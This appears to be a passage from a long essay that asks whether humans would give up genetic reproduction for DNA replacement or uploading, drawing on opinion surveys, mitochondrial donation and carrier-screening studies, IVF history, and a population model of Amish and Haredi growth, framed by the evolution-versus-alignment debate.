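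Sotala's view weakens the charge that humans have abandoned the purpose for which evolution made them, though he accepts the more modest lesson that a drive can keep operating after its consequences have changed. Whether or not fitness was ever a target, one can still count copies of human genes. If everyone took the rewrite, none would be left, even if selection had only ever favoured hunger, lust and tenderness towards infants.

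### Definitions that cannot fail

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives the most generous definition. In *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023), she argues that selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas that stay in people's minds and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. By that standard, humans may be doing astonishingly well, because their civilisation could spread to other stars and last for an extremely long time. But she thinks there is a large chance that humans will destroy themselves first.

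Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, replied that selection would favour individuals who were driving their own group to extinction, as long as their share of what remained went up. He cited the Price equation, a general formula for how traits change between generations, which has no term for the total number of copies of a gene. The island calculation is a simple case of it. The rule for A's share divides by the average number of children, so if good harvests led everyone to have twice as many, every variant's share would be the same as without the increase.

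Grace could accept this and say that she was describing something wider than the biologists' concept, but then hardly anything could count against her claim. One reader noted that every process eventually ends in a cold, dead universe, which will persist better than anything else ever has, so on a broad enough reading almost any process agrees with selection. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* accepted this consequence, and thought that nobody can ever be misaligned with natural selection because it is just what happens. TekhneMakre had complained that Cannell made a similar move by taking an extreme outcome of a search and then declaring that it had been the search's target all along.

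A definition can also be too narrow. If only DNA counts, human genes would be extinct in a world where everyone carried the old genome sequence in a sturdier molecule, yet few parents there would think they had given anything up. A sensible middle course is to count sequences that reproducing organisms pass from parent to child, whatever the molecule. By that standard, the pessimists are right that a complete rewrite ends a family's genetic line, and that an uploaded mind with its genome in an unused file has stopped reproducing genetically. But embryo selection, light editing and a change of molecule would not count as giving up one's genes.

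Parents needn't use this standard when they choose. The reader who wanted a child with her mother's eyes might be content with one whom a geneticist would call unrelated to her. Others might refuse a recoded genome that left every protein unchanged, because they had heard it was artificial. The geneticist's standard is the right one for deciding whether human genes have survived, but predicting whether people will give them up requires knowing what parents think they are keeping.

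## What people say and what they choose now

Nobody can yet offer parents a healthy child without DNA, so we don't know how they would respond. But people have said what they think of uploading and of altering human genes. Some couples who carry a serious disease have also had to decide whether to keep a genetic link to their child when choosing how to avoid passing the disease on.

### People who want to leave biology behind

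The people who speak most warmly about life beyond biology are a small group who have thought about it for years. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would succeed humans, and he thought of them as our offspring. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems by reward, told Patel in 2025 that he considers succession by digital minds or altered humans inevitable, and that people can choose to be proud of their successors as they would be of their children. Cannell, who shares part of this outlook, describes the "posthuman goal" in the discussion under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* as moving beyond biology and becoming "substrate independent", or able to live on more than one kind of hardware.

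People can hold these views about the future of humanity while wanting an ordinary family, as Cannell did when he wrote his. The views show that some people would be content with a world that contained few human genes, but not that those people would turn down a genetic child.

A commenter in the same discussion made the much broader claim that, of the people whose opinions on the subject they knew, "nearly all would like to transcend (or end) biological life". The commenter gave this as the first of several reasons for thinking that humanity is on course to abandon DNA. In a footnote, they conceded that the sample might not represent humanity, though it might represent people who work on AI.

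Cannell replied that most transhumanists, people who want technology to take humans past their biological limits, don't want to end biological life and would find the idea abhorrent. He also argued that moving to a post-biological state would no more end biology than biology ended geology. The commenter's phrase does combine two separate wishes. A woman who raises three children and uploads herself at eighty has transcended biology in her own case, but she has also passed on her genes as successfully as her neighbours.

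Cannell also replied that such opinions are about as useful for predicting the future as the opinions of people in 1900 were for predicting 2023. That is fair about technology but less fair about what people want. Few people in 1900 could have described an antibiotic, but they wanted their children to survive, and a forecast that parents would accept whatever kept their children alive would have done well. It is hard to tell which of today's opinions express a lasting want and which are reactions to something unfamiliar. If Cannell's objection holds, it also applies to opinions on his own side, and present enthusiasm for uploading is as poor a guide to the next century as present distaste for it.

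Cannell complained that the pessimists offer only speculation. Another participant replied that transhumanists already say they will give up their biological bodies at the first opportunity, and that these statements can be observed today. That is correct, but it leaves open how strong the evidence is. The commenter with the transhumanist acquaintances had described two possible worlds. In one, human drives promote genetic fitness only under conditions like those of the past. In the other, they still do so even when humans have vast power. The commenter thought observations such as these opinions were moderate to strong evidence for the first world.

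The existence of keen transhumanists is only weak evidence that technologically empowered humans would give up genetic reproduction, because a planet of eight billion people would probably contain some either way. Suppose the chance of finding a circle of them is 95% if empowered humans would give it up and 90% if they would keep it. Someone who started with even odds should then move only to about 51 to 49. A finding that most ordinary parents would give up having genetic children would be much stronger evidence, since it would be surprising in the second case.

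### Approving, wanting and giving up

Surveys include people outside this group, but they measure different attitudes. Someone may approve of others using a technology without wanting to use it, or want to use it but be unwilling to give up having genetic children for it. Only a willingness to give up genetic children bears directly on the claim that people would abandon genetic reproduction.

In late 2020, a survey asked professional philosophers up to 100 questions, and 1,785 of the 7,685 invited completed it. About 1,000 of them answered a question on whether a person survives or dies when a digital emulation replaces their brain. Of these, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies, and 27.5% the view that the person survives.

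This result comes from a question about what uploading does to a person. Critics of the abandonment claim sometimes cite it as a sign that people will refuse to upload, but a man who thinks uploading would kill him has good reason to refuse even if he cares nothing for his DNA. His answer is also little evidence of how he would feel towards a child whose mind had been digital from the start, because nobody would have to die to make one.

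The philosophers were less pessimistic about an imaginary teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. 40.1% said the person dies and 35.2% said the person survives. Uploading and teletransportation both replace the original with a copy, but the teletransporter's copy is living tissue, so some of the resistance to uploading seems to be to the digital medium. The comparison is rough because about 1,600 people answered the teletransporter question, many more than answered the one on uploading.

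Two other questions asked the philosophers what they would choose for themselves. Immortality appealed to 44.9%, while 41.3% would not choose it. Only 13.3% would enter an experience machine, an imagined device that gives people whatever experiences they like but cuts them off from the real world, and 76.9% would stay out. Those who would stay out care about contact with reality, which they would never notice was missing. A parent could likewise mind losing the genes in the DNA replacement offer, even though their absence would make no difference to daily life with the child.

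Among the philosophers, 64.2% thought human genetic engineering permissible and 19.5% did not. These answers show approval rather than willingness to use the technology, since a philosopher can think the law should allow a treatment she would never use. The question also didn't specify how many genes engineers would change, or why, so someone thinking only of repairing a single disease gene could answer yes and still be horrified by rewriting the whole genome.

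In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) gave 1,007 native English speakers a short story about mind uploading. In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny robots that replace his brain cells one by one and copy the brain's functions onto a computer. His body then collapses and he wakes up inside the machine. The researchers based the story on Yudkowsky's version of a procedure Moravec proposed. Participants rated nine statements about the scientist's conduct, such as whether he had acted in a morally correct way, on a scale from 1 to 7.

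Approval averaged 4.58 among participants who believed that nothing survives death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. The overall average, weighted by group size, was about 4.2, just above the middle of the scale. People who felt strongly that their own lives mattered in the great scheme of things approved slightly less. The correlation was −0.19, so this feeling accounted for less than 4% of the variation in approval.

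The wider public would probably approve less than these participants did. About two thirds of the sample were atheists or agnostics, and about 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. The story makes uploading easier to approve of because the scientist experiments only on himself and readers know that the procedure works. But the researchers had his body die so that readers would not imagine two copies of the same mind, and some low scores may reflect disapproval of a man who destroys his own body.

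The LessWrong post *study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* summarises four earlier studies from the same research programme, with 952 participants. People who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more, while those who feared death, or who knew and liked science fiction, condemned it less. People who score high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, also approve of it more. In *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), Laakasuo told PsyPost that the Machiavellianism study was not about people who call themselves transhumanists. His participants were closer to ordinary English speakers, so their answers are weak evidence of what drives committed enthusiasts.

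Laakasuo came closest to the subject of children when he tried to explain the result about sexual disgust. According to the University of Helsinki's *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), he suggested that the result makes sense because nobody could procreate biologically with a digitised person, and because digital copies could multiply by division, like amoebas, which would make sex obsolete. If this guess is right, some people already sense that uploading threatens reproduction, and recoil from it for that reason. But the participants rated a lone scientist's decision about his own brain, and the story involved no children.

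*A three-year follow-up study evaluating clinical utility of exome sequencing* includes a much smaller questionnaire that measured both approval and personal interest. The respondents were 36 parents of patients whose genetic conditions doctors had identified by reading the protein-coding parts of the patients' DNA. Nineteen thought that clinics should offer embryo testing to families like theirs, but only 13 would consider it for themselves, and 17 would not. For testing during pregnancy, 28 were in favour of offering it and 27 would consider it. So how well approval predicts personal interest can depend on the procedure. Embryo testing requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors collect eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory, and supporting that for others is much easier than going through it.

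None of these surveys asks people whether they would give up genetic children for something better. A survey could present the clinic's choice described earlier to a large sample and vary how much healthier the child without the parents' genes would be. The answers would still be stated preferences about a technology nobody has seen, but they would measure attachment to genes separately from fear of dying during an upload.

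### Giving up 37 genes

Some mothers already give up a small part of their genetic contribution for the sake of their children's health, through a treatment called mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA cause diseases that can blind or kill, and about one child in 5,000 is born with one. The mitochondrial genome has 37 genes, for 13 proteins and 24 RNA molecules that help to build them. The rest of a mother's genetic contribution, one copy of the nuclear genome, is about 190,000 times as long.

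Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, describe how the team in Newcastle, England, carries out mitochondrial donation. The embryologists fertilise the mother's eggs with sperm, nearly always the father's, and do the same with eggs from a healthy donor. Eight to thirteen hours later, each fertilised egg contains two pronuclei, the separate packets of DNA from the egg and the sperm. The embryologists remove both from the donor's fertilised egg and replace them with the parents' pair. The resulting child has the parents' nuclear DNA, but almost all of the child's mitochondria come from the donor.

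*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (2025), by McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, reports eight babies born after this procedure and one more pregnancy under way. A standard test found no faulty mitochondrial DNA in the blood of five of the babies. The other three had levels of 5%, 12% and 16%, which doctors consider too low to cause symptoms. All eight were healthy at birth and developing normally. Three later had medical problems. One had a form of infant epilepsy that stopped without treatment, another had a heart rhythm disorder that responded to medicine, and the third had a urinary tract infection that antibiotics cleared up. Few other mothers can have the treatment. *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA* lists only the United Kingdom and Australia as having regulated this form of it in law.

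These mothers gave up passing on their mitochondrial DNA to have healthier children, which a pessimist might see as what the abandonment claim predicts. Children inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mother, so a daughter born this way will pass the donor's version to her own children. But the mothers were trying to get rid of a gene variant that caused disease, and they still contributed their usual half of the child's nuclear DNA.

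The women who chose mitochondrial donation could instead have had a child from a donor's egg and their partner's sperm. *Endocrine Manifestations and New Developments in Mitochondrial Disease* notes that egg donation prevents a woman from transmitting faulty mitochondria at all, and it lists mitochondrial donation among the options for women who want a biologically related child. A shortage of donor eggs cannot explain the patients' preference for mitochondrial donation, because both treatments need them. In most of the Newcastle procedures, embryologists first created the embryo that egg donation would have used, then removed its nuclear DNA to make room for the mother's.

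To keep that link, the women took hormones so that doctors could collect their eggs, which egg donation would have spared them. They also accepted a new procedure that leaves some risk of passing on the faulty DNA. Of the 22 whose eggs the team fertilised, 14 had no confirmed pregnancy by the time of the report. In the earlier model, w is the weight a parent gives to her share of the child's genome. Either w was above zero for these women, or they wanted something that comes with the share.

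Egg donation and mitochondrial donation would both have let the mother carry the baby, so a wish to be pregnant doesn't explain the choice between them. A wish for a child who resembles her could explain it, as could unease about the donor, because in Britain a child from a donated egg can learn the donor's identity at 18, while a child born after mitochondrial donation cannot. Women who don't mind lacking a genetic link are also less likely to enter such a programme. Of 163 women whom the Newcastle clinic assessed, 70 were going ahead with either mitochondrial donation or embryo testing. Many of the rest were gathering information or waiting for a better time, and some were too ill or had too few eggs.

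### Embryo testing or a donor

Couples who carry other genetic diseases face a similar choice far more often. An Australian project, described in *Revising the reproductive story*, offered 9,107 couples free screening for about 750 serious childhood conditions. It found 175 couples, almost 2%, who had not known they had an increased chance of having an affected child. When both partners carry one faulty copy of the same gene, as can happen with cystic fibrosis, each child has a 25% chance of inheriting the disease.

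*Hereditary diseases and child wish* identifies three ways for couples at risk of passing on a hereditary disease to have a child related to them both. They can conceive naturally and accept the risk, test the fetus during pregnancy and decide whether to continue, or have IVF and test the embryos. They can also use a donor's egg or sperm, which gives up one parent's genetic link, or adopt, which gives up both.

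*Fragile X syndrome carrier screening accompanied by genetic consultation has clinical utility* reports the answers of 73 carriers of fragile X, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, who strongly favoured having a genetically related child. All 73 had learned their status before pregnancy, and 54 had planned or taken some step to reduce the risk. They could name more than one step.

| Step planned or taken | Carriers out of 73 | Genetic link to the child |
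|---|---|---|
| Embryo testing | 38 | both parents |
| Testing during pregnancy | 18 | both parents |
| Donor egg or sperm | 4 | one parent |
| No longer planning a pregnancy | 4 | no child |
| Adoption | 3 | neither parent |

So at most seven of the 73 were considering a child without a full genetic link to both parents. Couples at risk of having a child with cystic fibrosis gave similar answers. In *Sequencing as a first-line methodology for cystic fibrosis carrier screening*, 79% of those who were not yet expecting a baby planned or pursued embryo testing, and 5.2% planned or pursued adoption.

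These figures are good evidence that most such couples care about a genetic link, but poor evidence of how much they care. Embryo testing can avoid the disease about as well as a donor can, so a couple with even a slight preference for a related child would choose testing. Similarly, parents with a small w in the earlier model chose to repair a child's genes when a complete rewrite offered hardly anything more.

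The choices of couples who cannot get embryo testing, and who would not end a pregnancy, reveal more. Suppose a disease takes 40 healthy years from an affected child. A couple with a 25% risk faces an expected loss of ten years, which using a sperm donor would nearly eliminate. If they conceive naturally instead, and nothing else affects their choice, they must value the father's half of the child's DNA at more than ten healthy years. That puts w above 20, which is high enough to refuse several of the DNA replacement offers considered earlier. But other things do affect their choice. Donor treatment costs money, some religions forbid it, and a couple may think the disease is less bad than the 40-year figure implies.

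Many at-risk couples do nothing to reduce the risk, and some of them must be in this position. *Clinical utility of expanded carrier screening* (Johansen Taber, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 391 couples at high risk of having a child with at least one of 176 conditions. Of those who learned this before pregnancy, 77% planned or took steps to avoid having an affected child and 23% did not. Among the fragile X carriers, 26% did not. The researchers in the larger survey worked for Counsyl, a company that sold carrier screening. They had an interest in showing that couples act on the results, so they had little reason to overstate the 23%.

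### From intention to treatment

Many of these percentages combine couples who had acted with couples who only meant to, and what couples intend can differ widely from what they do. Although 79% of the cystic fibrosis couples planned or pursued embryo testing, only 26% of the pregnancies that followed screening came from it. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of couples and the other a share of pregnancies, and couples still in treatment had no pregnancy to count yet. But a gap that large suggests that a good number of couples who intended to test embryos conceived in the usual way.

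Other clinics have seen the same pattern. Of the 92 couples in *Challenges of Preimplantation Genetic Counselling in the Context of Cystic Fibrosis* who consulted specialists about embryo testing, 16 had so far been through at least one cycle of treatment. Eight of those couples had embryos suitable for transfer and went on to have unaffected children. *How will new genetic technologies, such as gene editing, change reproductive decision-making?* reports interviews with 25 high-risk Dutch couples, 19 of whom had opted for embryo testing. Of those 19, four had completed it, five were still in treatment, and ten had stopped because of a spontaneous pregnancy or for other reasons.

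This matters for the abandonment claim because every alternative to ordinary reproduction has to compete with sex, which is free and requires no clinic visits. Couples with a one in four risk of having a child with a serious disease, who said they wanted to avoid it, often went back to conceiving through sex when treatment was slow or failed. DNA replacement would have the same disadvantage at first. Defenders of the claim can reply that the disadvantage is temporary, since *If Anyone Builds It* assumes in its forecast that the treatment has become cheap and reliable. That is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend on convenience as well as on what parents value.

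Cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them, is another check on stated preferences. In the 2020 survey, 44.9% of the philosophers would choose immortality. Companies have offered cryonics for more than half a century, but they have preserved only several hundred people, and only a few thousand more have signed up.

The two figures are compatible because the philosophers were accepting immortality itself, while a cryonics customer pays tens of thousands of dollars or more for a small chance of a longer life. Some people who want the result don't believe in the method, or don't want to quarrel with their families about it. But anyone who had forecast demand for cryonics from what people say about immortality, ignoring these obstacles, would have predicted far more customers. Forecasters could make a similar mistake about transhumanists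 who promise to leave their bodies at the first opportunity. The first uploads will probably be expensive, unproven and fatal to the original body, and under those conditions they may not keep the promise.

Surveys can also understate what people will accept, because they may reject something when asked and accept it once their friends have it.

### Strangeness that wears off

IVF is the best example of how opinions about reproductive technology can change. Before Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England in 1978, many doctors, clergy and commentators condemned the idea as unnatural or feared that it would produce damaged children. The Catholic Church still opposes IVF, but well over ten million children have been born through it since then, and in most rich countries it is an ordinary medical treatment. A forecast based on a public poll from 1970 would have been badly wrong about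 how people would come to feel.

Embryo testing followed soon after. Doctors first used it to detect a single-gene disease, cystic fibrosis, in 1992, and within a generation it had become a routine option for couples like those above. Other new technologies for the body have also often lost their stigma with time, according to *Socio-technical context for insertable devices*. People once debated eyeglasses fiercely, and patients now accept pacemakers, although many people find the idea of a device inside the body repulsive.

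This history lends some support to the prediction in If Anyone Builds It that early holdouts against DNA replacement will fade away. People who refuse a child with new cells only because the idea seems weird may well change their minds, and surveys of present opinion can't identify them.

IVF became popular by giving people genetic children they could not otherwise have had. Embryo testing and mitochondrial donation also exist so that parents with a damaging gene can have a genetically related child. People objected to the methods, and when those objections faded, parents' attachment to genetic descent did not have to change. The techniques may even have strengthened that attachment by making a related child possible in more cases.

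Donor conception is the part of this history that involves giving up the genetic link, and it has become much more acceptable than it once was. Yet couples who use it mostly do so because one partner's eggs or sperm won't work, or because neither partner produces the kind they need. Hardly any fertile couples choose a donor to have a cleverer or healthier child, though they have been able to for decades. But a clever, healthy donor offers a much smaller improvement than the one Yudkowsky and Soares imagine.

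Age makes it hard to read a trend from surveys. Laakasuo and his colleagues consistently found that older people condemned uploading more than younger people did. Perhaps each generation is more relaxed about it than the last and opposition will die out, or perhaps people grow more cautious as they age. PashaKamyshev, the reader of Soares's essay, came to care about passing on his genome only after he had a child. If many people are like him, today's young enthusiasts will become more reluctant when they have children. Only a study that followed the same people for decades could distinguish these explanations.

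### What a large benefit might buy

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that sperm and egg banks pay their donors, and few people compete to donate. This is good evidence that most people have little interest in having genetic children whom somebody else will raise.

Yet the women in Newcastle went through months of treatment so that a child they would raise could have their nuclear genes. Both this and indifference to sperm banks fit a parent who wants the children she raises to be genetically her own, but doesn't care how many copies of her genes exist elsewhere. Soares is right that such a parent is nothing like a fitness maximiser. But DNA replacement would remove the genetic link to the children she wants it with, so her indifference to sperm banks doesn't predict that she would accept replacement.

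Infertile couples have faced the choice that most resembles the pessimists' offer. By giving up a genetic link they can have a child at all, which many people value more than any improvement in a child's health. Large numbers adopt or use donors, and they love their children. Even then, some people decline. Among the 73 fragile X carriers, as many had given up plans for a pregnancy as were considering a donor, though the numbers are tiny and some may already have had all the children they wanted.

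This is the best present evidence for the abandonment claim, because it shows that other considerations can outweigh real parents' attachment to genetic relatedness. It also shows how strong those considerations may need to be. Infertile couples commonly try for a related child first and turn to a donor or adoption when that fails, whereas parents offered DNA replacement could still have a related child. The treatment would have to be more attractive than having one, which most infertile couples would have chosen if they could.

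No clinic has ever offered fertile parents a large benefit that they could get only by giving up the genetic link to their child. Medicine has so far worked to prevent that choice from arising, by finding ways to bring the benefit to related children too. The claim that people would abandon genetic reproduction depends on this stopping at some point. Most of the 38 fragile X carriers who favoured embryo testing could expect to avoid the disease without a donor. Nobody knows how many of them would have accepted a donor if the donor's child could also have expected thirty more years of good health.

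## Whether those who refuse would repopulate

If 95% of people accepted DNA replacement or uploaded themselves, the remaining 5% would still number about 415 million, roughly the world's population in 1500. That population grew to eight billion in about five centuries, despite losing far more of its children to disease than people do today. So humanity would give up genetic reproduction only if nearly everyone accepted, or if the people who kept having genetic children stayed few.

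### Too diverse to leave together

In a 2022 exchange on LessWrong, Cannell doubted that humanity would ever collectively decide to upload, as another user had imagined. He replied that uploading might never become affordable for everyone and that, even if it did, people were too diverse for all of them to choose it over having children. He expected uploading to leave many people behind, as industrialisation had left behind the peoples who still have no contact with the outside world. He thought it more likely that humans would persist and perhaps settle the solar system while digital minds spread farther and faster.

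His example shows that some people would probably be left over, but not that they would flourish. Uncontacted peoples are few, and they survive largely where governments keep outsiders off their land. Most have never had a real offer of modern technology, so they have not refused it in the sense that matters here.

Cannell's 2023 essay, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, explains how a small remnant could grow large. Some people consciously try to have many descendants, and the genes behind that disposition would become more common if the other drives that lead to children failed too often. A commenter applied the same reasoning to countries with low birth rates, predicting that their populations would shrink and that groups with larger families, such as the Amish, would inherit the world.

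### How long a recovery would take

A simple model shows what this argument needs. Let s be the share of the old population that refuses. Each generation of refusers multiplies by g, which is 1.5 if every couple raises three children. A fraction d of the children accept the alternative when they grow up, and so leave the group. The group therefore multiplies by g(1 − d) per generation, and it has to grow by a factor of 1/s to regain the old population. If a generation lasts T years, then

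years to recover = T × ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g(1 − d))

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If 5% of people refuse (s = 5%), each refusing couple has three children (g = 1.5) and a generation lasts 28 years (T = 28), the refusers have to grow twentyfold to restore the original population. If none of their children leave, this takes a little over seven generations, or about 207 years. If 20% leave, the group grows by only 20% per generation and needs about 460 years. If a third leave, two of each couple's three children stay, so the group never grows. If more than a third leave, it dies out.

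| Share refusing | No children leave | 10% leave | 20% leave | A third or more leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 207 years | 280 years | 460 years | never |
| 1% | 318 years | 430 years | 707 years | never |
| 0.1% | 477 years | 644 years | 1,061 years | never |

The initial number of refusers matters much less than how many of their children stay. Cutting the refusers from 5% to 0.1% of the population slightly more than doubles the time they need to repopulate, but if d, the share of their children who leave, rises from 20% to 34%, they never repopulate.

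The model makes many simplifying assumptions, including that land and food are unlimited, that nobody joins the refusers from outside, and that g and d never change. It also assumes that all refusers are alike and that the people who accepted the alternative neither help nor hinder them. It tracks population size but not genetic variety. Eight billion descendants of a few small sects would carry far fewer of today's gene variants than eight billion descendants of a random 5% of humanity.

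Cannell's standard of a few million survivors doesn't require a full recovery. Refusers who merely held steady at 415 million would easily meet it.

### Groups that already grow this way

The Amish come closest to the model's refusers. They are Christians who live in rural settlements in North America and restrict their use of cars, telephones and computers. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that there are 421,200 of them, 32% more than in 2017. Almost all the growth comes from their own children. Families have five or more on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff's *Amish fertility in the United States* reports just over six lifetime births per woman, both in a government survey and in a large database of Amish households.

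With six children per couple, g is 3, and if 15% leave, the group multiplies by 2.55 per generation. The model predicts that it will double about every 21 years, close to what the Amish have done. The Amish are only one in 20,000 of the world's people today, but at their pace of the past nine years they would pass eight billion in about 320 years. Nobody expects this to happen, but it shows that even a very small remnant could matter. Two thirds of Amish children would have to leave for the growth to stop.

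The community seems to matter more than any inherited taste for large families in keeping children in the group. Shetler and Anderson (2025), in *Neighbors’ social attitudes predict variations in live births among the Amish*, studied 5,706 households in Holmes County, Ohio. Among families still likely to have children, the more lenient ones had more children if they lived near church leaders, but there was no such pattern among the stricter ones. A study of one moment in time can't show that the neighbours caused the difference, because couples who want many children may choose to live near the devout. Still, Amish families live among others who admire large families, and the limits on telephones and computers make those neighbours more important.

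The Amish would probably refuse to upload. Whether they would refuse DNA replacement is less clear, because their churches generally accept modern medicine and some inherited diseases are unusually common among them. Amish parents who refuse to own a car would be more tempted by a treatment that spared their child one of those diseases.

Other high-fertility groups are having smaller families. Israel's Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, number about 1.45 million, according to Israel National News. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2022* put their growth at around 4% a year, the fastest of any population in developed countries. But All Israel News reports that their fertility has fallen from about 7.3 children per family to 6.2 in two decades. It lists housing costs, more attention to women's well-being and more women with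 academic education among the reasons. The Taub Center's *Demography chapter, State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025) projects a further fall to 4.3. Hutterites, who farm communally and once averaged about nine children per family, now have smaller families and slower population growth, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*.

Even at 4.3 children per woman, the Haredim would keep growing unless more than half of their children left. So the decline in their fertility doesn't yet threaten the argument that those who refuse would repopulate, but a few more decades of decline would.

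### Do large families run in families?

Selection can raise birth rates only if the children of large families tend to have large families themselves. These children always make up a larger share of their generation than their parents did of theirs. If one couple has one child and another has three, the average couple has two children, but the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children.

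*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) adds this effect to the United Nations' method for projecting population. The heritability of fertility is the share of the variation in how many children people have that is due to genetic differences. Studies of twins and families in modern populations mostly put it between 0.2 and 0.4, and the paper uses 0.3. In its model, the average child comes from a family one child larger than the average family, so selection adds about 0.3 of a child per woman in each generation if nothing else changes. Including selection raises projected world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and the projected population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion.

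Birth rates have since fallen much faster than this. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's estimate for 2026, no higher than 2.19, is already below the level that Collins and Page projected for the 2090s. Selection could still raise fertility, but the decline shows that other forces can overwhelm it for decades. Collins and Page allowed for this by assuming in their projection that no new way of life appears that lowers fertility. One of their examples is virtual reality so attractive that it changes how much people deal with one another, and uploading would be a far bigger change than that.

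The figure of 0.3 is also uncertain. The statistician Ronald Fisher estimated a heritability of 0.4 by doubling the correlation he found between parents and children, who share half their genes. *The Biodemography of Fertility* points out that his sample was about 2,000 British aristocrats, and that doubling the correlation counts whatever parents pass on through upbringing as genetic. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate of about 0.15, which would halve the gain in each generation. The correlation between parents' and children's family sizes is weak too. In *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, each additional sibling is associated with having about 4% more children. At that rate, a woman with five siblings would have only about 17% more children than a woman with one.

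Collins and Page's critics argue that even a strong resemblance between mothers and daughters wouldn't guarantee growth. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* gives an example in which high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and low-fertility women have 0.33. Daughters of high-fertility women take after their mothers 80% of the time, and daughters of low-fertility women 75% of the time. Although one group is above replacement, the population ends up shrinking by a little over 1% per generation, because too many daughters leave the high-fertility group, even after counting those who join it. If nobody joined, the population would grow only if g(1 − d) were above 1, the same test as for the refusers.

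The critics also doubt that any group will stay fertile enough to pass the test. They looked at 48 mostly poorer countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births, and found falling fertility in all but two. In India, fertility was falling in all 16 groups they divided by region, religion, schooling, and urban or rural residence. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

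In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that selection could quickly reverse a decline in births, because he sees no sign of it in the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome. One of the 2018 paper's two writers replied that the doubt was fair, but that anyone who predicts lasting decline still has to explain how culture can keep cancelling an effect that accumulates with every generation.

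Neither side has measured whether a disposition to refuse DNA replacement passes from parent to child, the question that would matter most for refusers. Today's heritability figures may be a poor guide. Collins and Page note that among Danish twins, genetic differences explained almost none of the variation in women's fertility before birth rates fell, but as much as 40 to 50% while they were falling. Once people could choose their family size, differences in what they wanted began to affect fertility. DNA replacement might similarly reveal differences in how people feel about descent.

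### An offer that comes round again

The technology would have 207 years to improve during such a recovery, and two centuries ago surgeons had no anaesthetics. A commenter on Cannell's essay thought groups that change faster than selection works can resist it. The commenter also suspected that selection today acts more on cultures than on genes, and cultures are open to outside influence. Some communities hold out longer against small families, but none is immune. A fully immune community would have to be so rigid that the rest of the world would consider it abusive, especially to children, and wouldn't allow it.

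Those who refuse could depend heavily on the law, as Amish schooling shows. Amish children usually leave school after eighth grade, which keeps teenagers out of high schools where they might pick up other ambitions. Wisconsin fined parents for keeping their children out of school until the United States Supreme Court ruled for the parents in 1972. A court that weighed the children's interests differently could raise d in a few years. If DNA replacement protected children from every disease, some governments might treat withholding it as neglect, as some already do when parents refuse a blood transfusion for a dying child.

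Each generation would also face the choice again, because parents can refuse only for themselves and their young children. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues that separates what people prefer from how they actually live. It predicts that low fertility can't last unless people keep inventing new ways of life that favour small families, because otherwise the people who prefer large families gradually take over. If the model is right, one new technology would cause only a temporary dip in fertility, but a long series of better ones could keep the refusers few.

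The repopulation model can produce this if d rises. Suppose 10% of the refusers' children leave in the first generation, and the share rises by five percentage points each generation after that. With g at 1.5, the refusers grow from 5% of the old population to about 12% after 140 years, and for the first century an observer would think Cannell had been right. Then they decline, and after 280 years they are back below 5%.

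Selection pushes the other way, because children who leave don't pass on their willingness to leave to the group's next generation. Suppose d stays at 33% on average. If all families were alike, the group would barely grow and would need about 600 generations to recover. But suppose instead that only 5% of children leave in a fifth of the families, while 40% leave in the rest. The reluctant fifth multiplies by 1.425 per generation while the others shrink, and the group regains the old population in about 13 generations, or 364 years. This recovery requires the children who stay to be as reluctant to leave as their parents, which the critics of Collins and Page doubt.

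The outcome depends on whether reluctance is passed down reliably enough to persist as the offer improves. The Amish give some reason to think it could be. Shetler and Anderson put Amish retention at between about 80% and nearly 100%, depending on the group, since the 1950s, even as television, cheap air travel and the internet made life outside much more tempting. But a young person who leaves the Amish risks losing the community they grew up in, while a couple who could have a healthier child without moving away or changing their church might give up much less.

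### Land and power

People who left biology might also have power over people who stayed. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* imagined a lasting conflict between a small, technologically advanced elite and a more fertile majority. Today the majority would probably win because it is larger. Later, the elite might have robot armies, propaganda aimed at the majority's way of life, or a virus that made the majority infertile. The elite might also live so long that it grew even with few births per decade.

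Cannell expects less conflict, because digital minds would have little use for planets like Earth and could settle in cold places where living bodies can't survive. He noted that humans haven't exterminated ants, but ants survived partly because they are small and hard to get rid of, and humans have exterminated many animals that were worth hunting or lived on land humans wanted. Refusers would need farmland, water and energy, so their safety would depend on whether others wanted those things too. Even if they had three children per couple and almost all of those children also refused, their population could stop growing because others owned the land they needed to expand.

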